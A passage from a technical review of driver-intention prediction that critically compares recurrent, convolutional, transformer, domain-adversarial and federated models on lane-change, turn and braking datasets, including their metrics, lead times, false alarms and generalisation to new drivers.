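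Suppose the LSTM's scores over three steps are 1, 0 and 1 for "straight" and 0, 0.5 and 0 for "left". Choosing the best label at each step gives straight, left, straight, which is an unlikely way to drive. Let A be 1 for keeping the same label and −1 for changing it. "Straight" at all three steps then scores 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, while straight, left, straight scores 1 + 0.5 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. The all-straight sequence gets a probability of 66%, and straight, left, straight gets 2%. Kumar's Bayesian filter also suppressed stray readings, but it used only earlier readings and worked on the output of an already trained classifier. A CRF also uses later steps in the window and is trained together with the LSTM.

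*CaTFormer* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) lists precision of 92.0% for the forward-only network and 92.4% for the bidirectional one with a CRF, recall of 92.3% and 94.7%, and F1 of 92.1% and 93.6%. The F1 gain of 1.5 percentage points could be noise, since the standard errors of the forward-only network's precision and recall were above 2 points in the tests with a 0.8-second delay. The newer design adds both the backward pass and the CRF, so these scores can't show which of them helped, if either did.

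The 2020 paper also introduces a measure that combines F1 with lead time, and the new network scores 94.83% on it. A single number like this does not show whether a system tends to miss lane changes or predict them too late.

Stacking recurrent layers may by itself account for part of the progress on these recordings. The network in *Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks* feeds LSTM outputs into a GRU, much as the Toyota system does, but processes the sequence only forwards. Its F1 score of 91.3% is close to the bidirectional network's 93.6%, and its average lead time of 3.98 seconds is 0.8 seconds longer than Jain and colleagues' best network achieved. It also received gaze data, so the comparison is rough.

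### Later tests of the backward pass

*DriveNet* (M'haouach, Sassioui and colleagues, 2025) uses bidirectional LSTMs with attention to process face images, head and gaze features, and data on lanes, junctions and speed. It reports an accuracy of 91.24% four seconds before the manoeuvre on 594 of Jain and colleagues' clips.

That score is surprisingly high. Four seconds ahead, the network has only about the first second of each clip, from which Kung and colleagues' models predicted the correct manoeuvre in about 63% of cases. The cabin-only model in *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* was around 46% accurate four seconds ahead and 88% accurate at the end of the clip. M'haouach and colleagues cut the clips into one-second pieces, each starting 0.6 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring pieces overlap. If pieces of the same clip were in both the training and the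 test data, the network could have identified the clip from the driver's clothes or the light and output the label it had learned for it. Putting all the pieces of each clip in either the training or the test data would prevent this.

*Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* reports a larger gain from reading in both directions. Its bidirectional LSTM is 2.7 to 4.6 percentage points better than the forward-only one on the four reported measures. However, the paper presents these as results for recognising intention, and describes the bidirectional network as using future as well as past information. That is legitimate in recognition, because the window can include the manoeuvre itself.

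A study of motorway lane changes tested anticipation more strictly. Researchers recorded three drivers for about an hour each and compared several networks on six-second clips, 135 of lane changes and 66 of lane keeping. They counted a lane change as starting when the driver switched on the turn signal or, if the driver did not signal, first turned the wheel. This was on average 1.9 seconds before the wheels reached the lane marking. The networks received data on head and gaze, lane markings, speed and heading, but no steering or pedal signals.

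Two seconds before the maneuver began, a forward-only LSTM was right in 91.1% of cases and a bidirectional one in 92.5%, a difference of about three clips out of 201. Training three bidirectional networks on different random samples of the data and combining their predictions by vote raised accuracy to 94.5%. Over 20 random splits of the data, the combined networks were more accurate than a single bidirectional network by a statistically significant margin at half a second and two seconds before the maneuver, but not at three and a half seconds.

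A much simpler network with no memory did almost as well as the single bidirectional one, and its predictions two seconds ahead were right in 92.1% of cases. It received only the mean, spread, highest value and lowest value of each signal over the six seconds. These summaries discard the order of events, which recurrent networks are designed to learn. For these three drivers, how far and how much the head turned seems to have mattered more than the sequence of movements. The choice of signals also made a bigger difference than the direction in which the network read them. Without head and gaze data, early predictions became far less accurate.

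## Video networks and transformers that followed the recurrent models

The recurrent networks in the last two sections received only a short list of numbers, such as head movements and lane counts, that researchers or separate software had extracted from each video. The networks could not use anything the list left out. From 2019, researchers also trained networks on the video itself, so the networks learned what to measure as well as how to interpret it.

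### Learning movement from pixels

Gebert, Roitberg and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end Prediction of Driver Intention using 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a network with three parts. The first estimates optical flow, the distance and direction each pixel moves from one frame to the next. The second detects patterns in the flow with three-dimensional convolution. The third, an LSTM, handles videos of different lengths.

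A convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. In a three-dimensional convolution, the grid also covers several frames, so a grid of 3 × 3 pixels over three frames has 27 weights. If the weight is 1 on the centre pixel in the first frame, 1 on the pixel to its left in the third frame, and 0 everywhere else, a spot of brightness 1 that starts at the centre and moves one pixel left gives 2, while one that stays still or moves right gives 1. Training sets the weights, and further layers combine many such small responses into larger patterns, such as a turning head.

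A few hundred clips are too few to learn all this from scratch. Gebert and colleagues therefore took a network already trained on Kinetics, a large collection of videos of human actions, and fine-tuned it on Jain and colleagues' Brain4Cars clips. Using the cabin camera alone, it predicted the right manoeuvre in 83.1% of cases. The abstract reports this accuracy alongside a time of 4.07 seconds before the manoeuvre. However, Rong and colleagues list the 83.1% as a result for complete clips, so the 4.07 seconds is probably an average lead time, not the point at which the network reached that accuracy.

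Adding road video to this network made it worse, as an earlier section described. Rong and colleagues blame the lack of a road equivalent of Kinetics. Their own solution was to train the road part on a task that needs no manoeuvre labels: given five optical flow images, predict the one that comes a sixth of a second later. For this they used a convolutional LSTM, which replaces the multiplications in an LSTM's gates with convolutions. For example, the input gate becomes

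iₜ = σ(W₁ ∗ xₜ + U₁ ∗ hₜ₋₁ + V₁ ⊙ cₜ₋₁)

where ∗ stands for convolution. The memory is then a stack of images instead of a list of numbers, so it can record where in the view something moved. A final classifier combines this memory with features from the cabin video.

With complete clips, the road video raised F1 from 75.5% to 84.3%. When the clips ended two or three seconds before the manoeuvre, it added only about 2 percentage points. At the end of the clip, the road network alone identified 88% of left turns and 89% of right turns, but only 55% of left lane changes and 37% of right ones. A car usually slows down before it turns, and the road camera records that directly. Much of the road video's contribution may therefore have been evidence of a manoeuvre the driver had already begun.

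### Attention instead of a running memory

A recurrent network must select what to store when a glance happens, before it has processed what follows, whereas a transformer keeps every moment in the window and afterwards uses attention to weight them by relevance.

For the moment it is processing, the network calculates a list of numbers called a query, q. For every moment s in the window it calculates a key, kₛ, and a value, vₛ. The output is a weighted sum of the values:

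output = Σ aₛvₛ, with aₛ = softmax(q · kₛ ÷ √d)

The product q · kₛ is large when the query and key match, and d is the length of the lists. Suppose the window has five steps and the driver glanced left at the second. If that step scores 3 and the others score 0, the glance gets 83% of the weight and each other step gets about 4%. The glance would get the same weight at the first or fourth step, whereas a recurrent memory may fade a little at every step.

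A transformer must compare each frame with every frame, including itself, so 150 frames need 22,500 comparisons. These comparisons don't account for the order of the frames, so researchers have to add numbers that mark each frame's position.

Attention brings little benefit on short sequences of well-chosen features. Kung and colleagues compared an LSTM with a transformer and found almost equal accuracy and average lead time (4.34 and 4.35 seconds, respectively).

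Attention is more useful for relating parts of pictures to one another. *CEMFormer* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2023) cuts each cabin and road image into 196 patches and uses attention to compare all 392 with one another, so the network can relate the driver's face directly to a lane on the road. Four extra lists of numbers, called memory tokens, take part in the comparison and carry information to the next time step, so the network is still recurrent between steps.

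Ma and colleagues also added a penalty for implausible predictions, such as a left lane change from the leftmost lane or a turn far from any junction. If the network gives such a manoeuvre a probability p, the penalty is −log(1 − p), which is 0.11 for a probability of 10% and 0.69 for 50%. The network needs the lane and junction labels only in training. The memory tokens alone raised F1 from 76.0% to 81.4%, the penalty alone to 80.4%, and the two together to 87.1%. CEMFormer's accuracy, though, was only 1.4 points higher than that of Rong and colleagues' network, and it varied by about 3 points between the five parts of the data.

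### How CaTFormer combines the two views

CaTFormer, the 2025 network by Wang and colleagues, processes cabin and road images in separate streams. One pretrained network reduces each cabin image to 64 numbers describing the driver's face, and another reduces the optical flow of each road image to 32. The main version adds the car's speed to both lists.

The cabin and road streams then exchange information with a delay of one frame. Each stream's query comes from its own current frame, and the key and value come from the other stream's previous frame. The delay reflects the idea that a cause has to come before its effect.

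Next comes a step meant to remove chance correlations. Suppose most of the right turns in the training data happened to take place on overcast days. A network might then treat grey light as a sign of a right turn. CaTFormer repeats the attention step with the road features replaced by their average over all the frames and clips it is processing together, which Wang and colleagues call a neutral baseline. It then subtracts the second result from the first:

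Δₜ = A(cabinₜ, roadₜ₋₁) − A(cabinₜ, average road)

The difference is supposed to isolate the influence of this particular road scene on the driver. The network removes any part of Δ that still points in the direction of the average, multiplies the rest by a learned gate g, and adds it to the features X of the last frame:

h = X + gΔ

The final part makes a rough initial prediction from the road stream, then weighs the evidence from the cabin, the road and the two combined.

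### Is "causal" the right word?

CaTFormer's design does not establish what the driver would have done if the road had been different, which a causal claim about driving would require. The delay gives only the order of events, and one event can follow another because something else causes both. For example, a driver's decision to overtake may produce a glance at the mirror and then a drift towards the lane marking, without the glance causing the drift.

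The neutral baseline is an average, not a road that any driver faced, so there is no record of how drivers behave on it. Because the average is the same at every moment, attention returns only a transformed version of it. Subtracting that measures how far the road scene differs from a typical one, but an unusual feature can match a manoeuvre by chance as easily as a common one. The network also adds the difference to the original features instead of replacing them, so any chance correlations in those features remain. The average includes other clips in the same batch, so a car on the road would need a substitute for it, which Wang and colleagues do not describe.

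Their own tests give the step modest support. Adding it to a plain two-stream transformer raised F1 on complete clips from 95.8% to 97.0%, but lowered it from 63.2% to 61.1% when the model saw only the first second of video. The best result at that point, 65.6%, came from a version with the delay and the final weighting but without the baseline. These differences may be noise, but if the step removed misleading patterns, one would expect it to help most early in the clip, where evidence is scarce and chance patterns should do the most harm.

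Wang and colleagues tested CaTFormer only on different parts of the same recordings. Their results support the claim that it predicts accurately, but not that it has found the causes of drivers' behaviour. A better test would change the chance patterns, for instance by using other roads and drivers, and check whether CaTFormer lost less accuracy than the plain transformer.

### Accuracy when the video ends earlier

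CaTFormer's reported F1 of 98.6% is for video that runs up to the start of the manoeuvre. The table shows how F1 changes when the video stops earlier. The second row gives results for the plain transformer, without CaTFormer's three additions.

| F1 when the video ends before the manoeuvre by | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaTFormer | 98.6% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 78.4% | 63.7% |
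| Plain two-stream transformer | 95.8% | 94.2% | 85.4% | 73.7% | 63.2% |
| *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* | 98.9% | 93.4% | 84.5% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| Rong and colleagues, cabin and road | 84.3% | 78.9% | 70.6% | 60.3% | 53.4% |

A network's score at zero seconds is a poor guide to how well it gives early warning. The first and third networks score almost the same at zero seconds but are 11.5 points apart at four seconds. Rong and colleagues' network is more than 14 points behind the third at zero seconds but slightly ahead of it at four.

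A prediction at zero seconds also comes too late to be a warning. Ma and colleagues explain that a turn counts as starting only when the car begins to rotate. In the gentle lane change from earlier sections, the car has already been moving sideways for about 2.4 seconds at the labelled start, so video that ends one or two seconds before then can still show some of this movement. For that lane change, only the last two columns measure prediction before the car starts to move sideways, and CaTFormer scores 78.4% and 63.7% there.

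The decline gets steeper with each extra second of notice, although Wang and colleagues describe it as nearly linear. CaTFormer loses 1.2 points for the first extra second, 7.3 for the second, 11.7 for the third and 14.7 for the fourth. A designer who wants three seconds' notice instead of two therefore gives up many more points than the first loss would suggest.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

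Researchers often rank networks by their Brain4Cars scores, even though the scores do not all come from the same clips. The public release lacks some of the original events, so Ma and colleagues, who used 594 clips, left Jain and colleagues' results out of their comparison. Wang and colleagues also used 594 clips but included those results. *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* used only the 455 clips that last a full five seconds. Its test set had 91 of them, so an accuracy of 98.9% means one mistake. The number of clips can also change within a study. Rong and colleagues used 585, but only 490 were long enough to test predictions four seconds ahead.

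The inputs differ too. CaTFormer scored 97.6% with video alone and 98.6% with video and speed. Wang and colleagues compared the higher score with those of networks that used only video. They also call 98.6% a new record, although their comparison leaves out the 98.9% from 2021.

A less obvious problem is that the papers calculate recall differently. Suppose drivers make 100 left turns, and a network predicts 80 of them correctly, predicts lane changes for 15 and predicts straight driving for the other 5. Jain and colleagues count both kinds of error, so recall is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%. Wang and colleagues count only the 5 predictions of straight driving as errors and leave out the other 15 turns, so recall is 80 ÷ 85, or 94%. Rong and colleagues count every error, but unlike Jain and colleagues they include straight driving as a fifth class when they average recall across classes.

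The choice of formula matters little for CaTFormer's headline score. Its precision of 98.7% allows very few confusions, and the stricter formula would still give a recall of about 97% or more. The choice could matter much more for predictions made four seconds ahead, where mistakes are common. Wang and colleagues give only F1 for the shortened clips, so the difference can't be calculated.

Retraining the same network can also change its score by more than the gaps between competing networks. Wasi, Gangisetty and colleagues retrained several earlier networks on Brain4Cars for *Early Anticipation of Driving Maneuvers*. CEMFormer's F1 fell from 87.1% to 82.7%. The accuracy of Gebert and colleagues' network with cabin video fell from 83.1% to 74.1%. Adding road video raised that accuracy to 77.2%, whereas it had lowered accuracy in the original results. However, the retrained figures for Gebert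 and colleagues' network with road video alone are identical to those for a different dataset, including the margins of error, which suggests a copying mistake. Differences of 2 or 3 points between published scores are therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another.

### Recordings that start before the manoeuvre

Wasi and colleagues argue that most datasets for this task contain too little of the driving before a manoeuvre, so networks recognise the manoeuvre instead of anticipating it. Their dataset, DAAD, includes the seconds before each manoeuvre as well as the manoeuvre itself. It has 2,028 samples of 5 to 35 seconds from 18 drivers. Cameras cover the front, the rear, both sides and the driver, and a pair of glasses records the driver's view and gaze.

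With all views and gaze, their transformer was right in 65.6% of cases when it had the whole video, but in only 37.7% at the moment the manoeuvre began. The drop shows how much of its success depended on video of the manoeuvre in progress. Wasi and colleagues compare its accuracy with random guessing among seven manoeuvres, which would be right about 15% of the time. This comparison is lenient because some manoeuvres are more common than others, so always predicting the most common one would do better than random guessing.

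The cabin camera mattered less than it had on Brain4Cars. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 5.1 for the front camera. Wasi and colleagues suggest that drivers in Brain4Cars clips clearly turn their heads towards the manoeuvre, whereas drivers in longer, busier scenes look around in more complicated ways. Another possible explanation is that these scores are for whole videos, in which the front camera shows the car turning. Testing each camera on only the seconds before the manoeuvre would distinguish between these explanations. Accuracy also fell from 69.6% in the morning to 56.5% at night.

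### Predictions that come with reasons

Drivers may accept a warning more readily if the system can give a reason for it. Karuppasamy and colleagues built DAAD-X from 1,568 clips in DAAD by having annotators choose explanations for each manoeuvre. The annotators chose from fixed lists, with 17 explanations about the road and 15 about the driver's gaze. One road explanation is that a left turn is coming up ahead.

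The network is a concept bottleneck model. It first gives each of the 17 road explanations a score, then predicts the manoeuvre from those scores alone. Because the last step is a weighted sum, anyone can check which explanations contributed most to a prediction. Before the bottleneck, the network merges similar parts of the video across frames, so an explanation can refer to one object, such as a traffic light, as it moves through the view.

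With a convolutional network as its base, the model predicted 73.2% of manoeuvres correctly, compared with 74.8% for the same base without a bottleneck. Giving reasons therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, but the reasons were often wrong. Accuracy on the explanations was 28.3%, and 31.2% for the best version, which used a transformer.

It is also doubtful that the predictions are based on the explanations. When Karuppasamy and colleagues trained the model without rewarding correct explanations, its explanation accuracy was zero, but it still predicted 72.1% of manoeuvres. The 17 scores can evidently carry the information needed for a prediction even when they don't match their labels. Annotators also inferred those labels from the video, and a driver might have had another reason.

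Karuppasamy and colleagues also shuffled the order of the frames. The transformer became much less accurate, but the convolutional network was hardly affected, which suggests that single frames hold much of the information needed to predict these manoeuvres. The results from the simple network without memory in the previous section also suggest this.

### Forecasting the driver's movements

*Driver-WM* (Chi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the driver's body will move instead of naming the next manoeuvre. It is a world model, a network that forecasts how a situation will develop step by step. It starts with features from a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text together, without changing that model. From five frames covering about a second and a half, it forecasts the positions of 136 points on the driver's body in the next five frames. A gate controls how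 much the view of the road influences each step.

Driver-WM's forecasts were off by an average of 71.5 pixels in images 1,920 pixels wide. Assuming that the driver would not move gave a smaller error, 52.9 pixels, because drivers sit still most of the time. In the tenth of clips with the most movement, Driver-WM had a smaller error at the last forecast step, 155.8 pixels compared with 178.6 for the assumption of no movement. Averaged over all five steps, its advantage in those clips was about one pixel.

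Chi and colleagues also tested whether the road view matters. Removing it from the trained network changed the forecasts by 13 pixels on average. But a version trained without the road view was about as accurate as the full one, with an error of 71.7 pixels, so the road view seems to add little to forecasts of posture over such a short time. They say they use these tests to study the network and do not claim to estimate causal effects. This is a more careful position than the one taken for CaTFormer.

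On the much larger DriveMotion recordings, Wang and colleagues found that an adapted Driver-WM forecast posture less accurately than a plain transformer. Forecasting posture would help driver assistance mainly if it gave earlier notice of a manoeuvre, which Chi and colleagues did not test.

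## From test clips to unfamiliar drivers and continuous driving

The networks described so far were tested on short clips, many of which researchers selected because a manoeuvre followed, whereas most driving is uneventful. The test clips also often show drivers who appear in the training clips, but a system in a car on sale has to work for new drivers. For both reasons, the networks will probably perform worse on the road than in these tests.

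### False predictions per hour

Figures from the Toyota system show how much the rarity of manoeuvres matters. Olabiyi and colleagues recorded about 35 hours of driving, and their bidirectional network reads five seconds at a time. The recordings divide into about 25,200 consecutive windows of that length (35 × 3,600 ÷ 5). Only 1,033 of these windows (4.1%) would come before braking, compared with 40% of the balanced examples. The network predicted 70% of braking events three seconds ahead, with a false positive rate of 12%. The table applies these two rates to both sets of windows.

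| | Balanced examples | 35 hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Windows before braking | 1,033 | 1,033 |
| Uneventful windows | 1,550 | 24,167 |
| Correct predictions (70%) | 723 | 723 |
| False predictions (12%) | 186 | 2,900 |
| Precision | 80% | 20% |

Over 35 hours, 2,900 false predictions come to about 83 an hour, or one every 43 seconds. To average one an hour, the system could make only 35 false predictions in 24,167 uneventful windows, a false positive rate of 0.14%. A higher threshold would lower both the false positive rate and recall, and the paper doesn't show how much recall would be left.

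The calculation assumes that the system makes one prediction per window and that the test rates hold for all uneventful driving. A system that updates its prediction ten times a second has more chances to be wrong, although many of its errors would merge into one. Before balancing, the braking data had 1,836 uneventful examples, or about two and a half hours, so most of the uneventful driving was not in the test. The count of braking events may also be too low, since it comes from an automatic recognition program. If drivers braked three times as often, precision would be 45%, but the system would still make about 76 false predictions an hour. A car can suppress many of these by warning only when there is a hazard.

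### Running a predictor continuously

In *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron*, Shou, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested a predictor on continuous recordings instead of selected clips. The recordings came from roadside cameras on a Californian motorway, so they contained no information about the drivers. The predictor, a small network without memory, predicted left lane changes from a vehicle's lane and its distance and speed relative to three neighbouring vehicles.

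The network was 71% accurate on balanced windows. The researchers then ran it once a second on 407 vehicles that were not in the training data. It predicted 62% of lane changes, with a false positive rate of 32%, which would mean about 19 minutes of false predictions in every hour of lane keeping.

The output also flickered. For one vehicle, the network predicted a lane change four seconds ahead, then stopped predicting it for three seconds, and predicted it again as the lane change happened. Holding each prediction for longer raised the share of lane changes predicted to 75%, but the false positive rate rose to 46%. Averaging recent outputs lowered the false positive rate only to 31%, which suggests that most false predictions came in long runs.

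Shou and colleagues emphasise that holding predictions raised the average notice from 6.35 to 8.05 seconds. But an alarm that is on nearly half the time will often be on already when a lane change starts, and one that was always on would predict every lane change and give the longest notice.

False predictions are much rarer when the system waits for the car to start moving sideways. *Prediction of Lane-Changing Maneuvers with Automatic Labeling and Deep Learning* (Mahajan, Katrakazas and Antoniou, 2020) used sideways speed and acceleration from drone recordings of German motorways. Its LSTM, set to predict half a second ahead, gave a false prediction for 75 of 4,517 vehicles that stayed in lane, or 1.66%. The drones followed each vehicle for about 410 metres on average, so this is roughly one false prediction every 25 kilometres, or four an hour at 100 kilometres per hour.

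Precision was about 99% on a test set in which 58% of vehicles changed lane. In the full collection of recordings, only about 5% changed lane, and the same error rates would give a precision of 76%. The LSTM was also less accurate when it had to predict further ahead. Its accuracy on validation data fell from 98.8% at half a second to 88% at three seconds.

### Drivers outside the training data

If clips of the same driver are in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by learning that driver's habits, such as how far they turn their head before changing lanes. A stricter test is to train the network without any clips of one driver, test it on that driver, and repeat this for each driver.

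Tonutti, Ruffaldi and colleagues made this comparison in *Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). They trained their recurrent network on Jain and colleagues' Brain4Cars clips and recorded 113 clips of five people playing a truck-driving game, modified to use a car. The table shows F1 scores.

| Test | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial training | The same, with pretraining |
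|---|---|---|---|
| Clips from all drivers mixed | 91.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| One new driver, average of six | 58.0% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| New drivers in the simulator | 29.0% | 42.6% | 62.7% |

Without adaptation, F1 was 33 percentage points lower for a new driver than for a familiar one. Average lead time was still 3.8 seconds, because it counts only correct predictions. The network could predict the simulator clips when it was trained on labelled examples of them, reaching 82.0%, or 90.8% if it had first trained on Brain4Cars, although these tests mixed the five drivers.

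Testing on unfamiliar drivers does not always reduce accuracy so much. In *VISTA-DZ*, Wei, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted whether drivers approaching a yellow light would stop or go. Accuracy was 93.3% when data from all 20 simulator drivers were mixed across the training and test sets, and averaged 90.2% when each driver was held out in turn. The task has only two possible answers, and the model uses the car's approach to the junction, which may vary less between drivers than their head movements do. Even with a high average, a model can work badly for some drivers.

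Models can also lose accuracy when they are used in a new place. De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025), in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, predicted lane changes by surrounding vehicles in Germany and Hong Kong. Accuracy was 85.4% when training and test data came from the same dataset and 71.9% when they came from different ones. Training on both datasets gave 86.8%, which solved the problem for these two places, though not necessarily for a third.

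Many newer studies still leave out tests on unfamiliar drivers. CaTFormer reached an F1 of 98.6% in five-fold cross-validation on Brain4Cars, but Wang and colleagues do not mention keeping the drivers in the training and test sets separate. Alosaimi and colleagues used brain signals but did not test on new drivers or routes. They leave both to future work, along with data in which manoeuvres are rare.

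### How domain-adversarial training works

Domain-adversarial training adapts a network to a new driver without labels for that driver's manoeuvres. It aims for features that predict manoeuvres but don't reveal whose clip they came from. The network has three parts:

1. A feature extractor, here the LSTM and GRU layers, turns a clip into a list of numbers.
2. A manoeuvre classifier uses those numbers to predict the manoeuvre.
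3. A domain classifier uses the same numbers to predict whether the clip shows the new driver or one of the original drivers.

Half of each training batch comes from the original drivers and half from the new one. The new driver's clips have no effect on the manoeuvre classifier's error, because the training program gives them a weight of zero there. They count only towards the domain classifier's error. The feature extractor's training minimises

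L = L(manoeuvre) − λ L(domain)

Because of the minus sign, the extractor is trained to make the domain classifier worse, while the classifier is trained normally to tell the drivers apart. A gradient reversal layer between the two makes this possible by passing the features forward unchanged and multiplying the gradient by −λ during backpropagation.

Suppose a small increase in one of the extractor's weights would lower the manoeuvre error by 0.10 and the domain error by 0.20. Ordinary training would increase the weight. With λ at 1.1, the value Tonutti and colleagues used, the increase would change L by −0.10 + 1.1 × 0.20 = +0.12, so training reduces the weight instead, because the feature it strengthens helps to identify the driver more than it helps to predict the manoeuvre. Setting λ too high makes the network discard too many useful features, while setting it too low leaves the features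 specific to the original drivers.

The method could help with a driver whose stiff neck allows only slight head turns. The size of the turn identifies this driver, so training favours a feature that works for everyone, such as its direction. Pretraining the extractor on the original drivers' labelled clips gives it useful features to start from, which probably explains the further gain in the table.

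Tonutti and colleagues suggest that a car could collect the unlabelled clips during its first drive. Their experiment was easier, because researchers had selected the new driver's clips, most of them from before a manoeuvre. A first drive would be mostly uneventful, so the domain classifier could recognise the new driver's clips by their lack of manoeuvres, and training would then push the extractor to discard the features that reveal manoeuvres. The car would need to balance the clips first, perhaps with an automatic recognition program like Toyota's. Such a program would also label the clips, so the car could train on them directly.

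### One model for everyone or one for each driver

A network trained on one person's driving can learn that person's habits instead of an average. Olabiyi and colleagues found that their networks predicted one driver's braking more accurately than the braking of all five drivers combined. They see this as a sign that a car could train its network on its own driver. But that driver may have been the most predictable of the five. To show that personal training helps, they would have had to test the general network on the same driver.

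The drawback is that one person produces little data. The Toyota recordings contain 234 lane changes, or about 6.7 an hour. At that rate, someone who drives an hour a day would take about five months to make 1,000 lane changes.

Federated learning trains a shared network on recordings from many cars without sharing the video. Each car trains a copy of the network on its own recordings and sends only the weights to a server, which averages them, usually giving more influence to cars with more data. Suppose three drivers have 600, 300 and 100 clips, and local training sets one weight to 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 respectively. The average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28, so the shared network suits the third driver badly.

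Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PFL-LSTR*, averaged only part of the network across cars. The cars share an encoder, which summarises up to 12 seconds of older video, but each car keeps its own decoder for the latest three seconds. The researchers tested this on about four hours of motorway driving by three people. During training, precision for one driver stayed below 20% with the fully shared network but reached 70% with the partly personal one.

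The final results are more mixed. For lane keeping, the partly personal network scored 78% for the first driver, compared with 32% for the shared one. For the second driver both scored 95%, and for the third they scored 98% and 96%. The shared network's learning rate was 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate for the partly personal network's encoder, so it may have learned less in the same number of rounds. Du and colleagues compared their network with networks trained on one driver alone for training speed but not for final precision, so the value of sharing remains unclear.

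*FedPRM* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) fits a model to each driver's data in a federated system and reports an F1 of 95.2% on Brain4Cars. Wang and colleagues list 94.2% for a version called "Central", presumably trained on all the data in one place. The personal models had higher precision (99.0% compared with 94.4%) but lower recall (92.0% compared with 94.3%). That would be a good trade-off for a warning system if it holds up on more than a few hundred clips.

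Grouping similar drivers is a compromise. *Driver Monitoring-Based Lane-Change Prediction* (2023) describes a system that groups simulator drivers by head position and how long they prepare for a lane change. Compared with ordinary federated learning, the system missed 27.8% fewer lane changes but gave only 0.2% fewer false alarms.

Another approach is to give a shared network a description of the driver. In VISTA-DZ, a vision-language model studies plots of a driver's past approaches to yellow lights and describes the driver's style in words. The system converts the text into numbers and uses them to adjust each feature f of the current approach:

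f′ = γf + β

Suppose slowing down produces a feature of 0.5 and β is 0. A γ of 1.4 might raise the feature to 0.7 for a driver who nearly always stops after slowing, while a γ of 0.4 might lower it to 0.2 for one who often slows and then drives through. The system needs no retraining for a new driver, but it does need some of that driver's past approaches, and Wei and colleagues note that one person may provide only a handful.

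Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates what a driver cares about, such as saving time or avoiding effort, from the driver's past choices. In a common form of the method, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose overtaking saves 2 units of time and takes 1 unit of effort, and staying in lane scores 0. A driver who gives time a weight of 1 and effort a weight of 0.5 scores overtaking at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and overtakes with a probability of 82%. With a weight of 0.3 for time and 1 for effort, the score is −0.4 and the probability is 40%.

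Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Driving Intention Prediction With Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to driver intent. Wang and colleagues list this method's F1 on Brain4Cars as 94.5% for complete clips and 55.4% four seconds ahead, compared with 98.6% and 63.7% for CaTFormer, which is not individualised. These scores show no early advantage from knowing a driver's preferences, which should help most before the driver has done anything visible, but the two networks also differ in many other ways.

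The best-supported choice for now is a shared network with a small part adapted to each driver. It can work from the first drive and needs less data per driver than training a separate network for each person. The evidence is limited because the studies comparing shared and personal models use few drivers or selected clips.

### When does a lane change begin?

Lead time depends on where researchers mark the start of a lane change. The table compares four definitions, using the same gentle lane change as before (0.3 metres per second squared, with the wheels 0.9 metres from the marking). It assumes that the car is 1.8 metres wide and that a system predicts the lane change one second before the car starts to move sideways.

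| Point that counts as the start | Example | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| The car starts to move sideways | Labels used by Mahajan and colleagues | 1.0 s |
| Sideways speed reaches 0.15 metres per second | Jokhio and colleagues | 1.5 s |
| A wheel touches the lane marking | Jain and colleagues | 3.4 s |
| The centre of the car crosses the marking | McCall and colleagues | 4.5 s |

The same prediction has more than four times as much lead time under the last definition as under the first. Mahajan and colleagues use both. They label the whole sideways movement as the lane change, which lasts 5.68 seconds on average, but measure lead time back from the moment the car's centre crosses the marking. Their average lead time is 3.18 seconds. If the car crosses the marking about halfway through the movement, it has been moving sideways for about 2.8 seconds, so the prediction comes only about 0.3 seconds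 before the movement starts.

They label the data automatically by grouping moments with similar sideways speed and acceleration. A classifier then learns the boundary between the groups with 99.8% accuracy. That figure measures agreement with the automatic groups, since there were no human labels.

Identifying when a driver starts preparing is even harder, and Shou and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how long preparation takes. They labelled the last five seconds before each lane change as positive and an earlier five seconds as negative, and left out up to 15 seconds in between. The gap improved the scores, partly because it removed the moments that are hardest to classify, but a system on the road has to make predictions during those moments too.

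### Missing signals and poor light

The effect of losing a sensor can vary greatly between drivers. When Du and colleagues trained their network without the rear camera, the lane-keeping score fell from 78% to 24% for the first driver and from 98% to 52% for the third, but stayed at 95% for the second. The first driver often looked around without changing lane, and the rear view seems to have helped the network recognise this. A camera failure during a drive could lower the score more than training without the camera did, because the network would have been trained to rely on it.

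The Toyota system fills gaps in its data by extrapolating missing measurements and repeating the last value for categories, such as whether a junction is ahead. If a head tracker fails during a shoulder check, repeating its last value would make the head appear still, while extrapolating could continue a turn that has already ended. Marking the value as missing in the network's input and training the network on examples with missing signals would be safer.

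Sunglasses can hide the eyes from the camera but leave the head visible. Tonutti and colleagues found that their network lost little accuracy without gaze data, but they did not test it on drivers wearing sunglasses, which may also disrupt the face tracker. Darkness can affect every camera. Wasi and colleagues found that accuracy was 13 percentage points lower at night than in the morning, although differences in traffic may explain part of the gap.

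### Can the system trust its own probabilities?

Tonutti and colleagues' results allow a rough check of calibration. Their network predicted a manoeuvre only when its probability exceeded 90%, so at least nine in ten predictions should have been right if the probabilities were well calibrated. Precision was 92.3% with all drivers mixed, but 60.9% for a new driver and 27.3% for the simulator drivers. The network's probabilities were therefore far too high for people it had not trained on. Domain-adversarial training with pretraining raised the last two figures to 77.7% and 72.6%, both still well below 90%.

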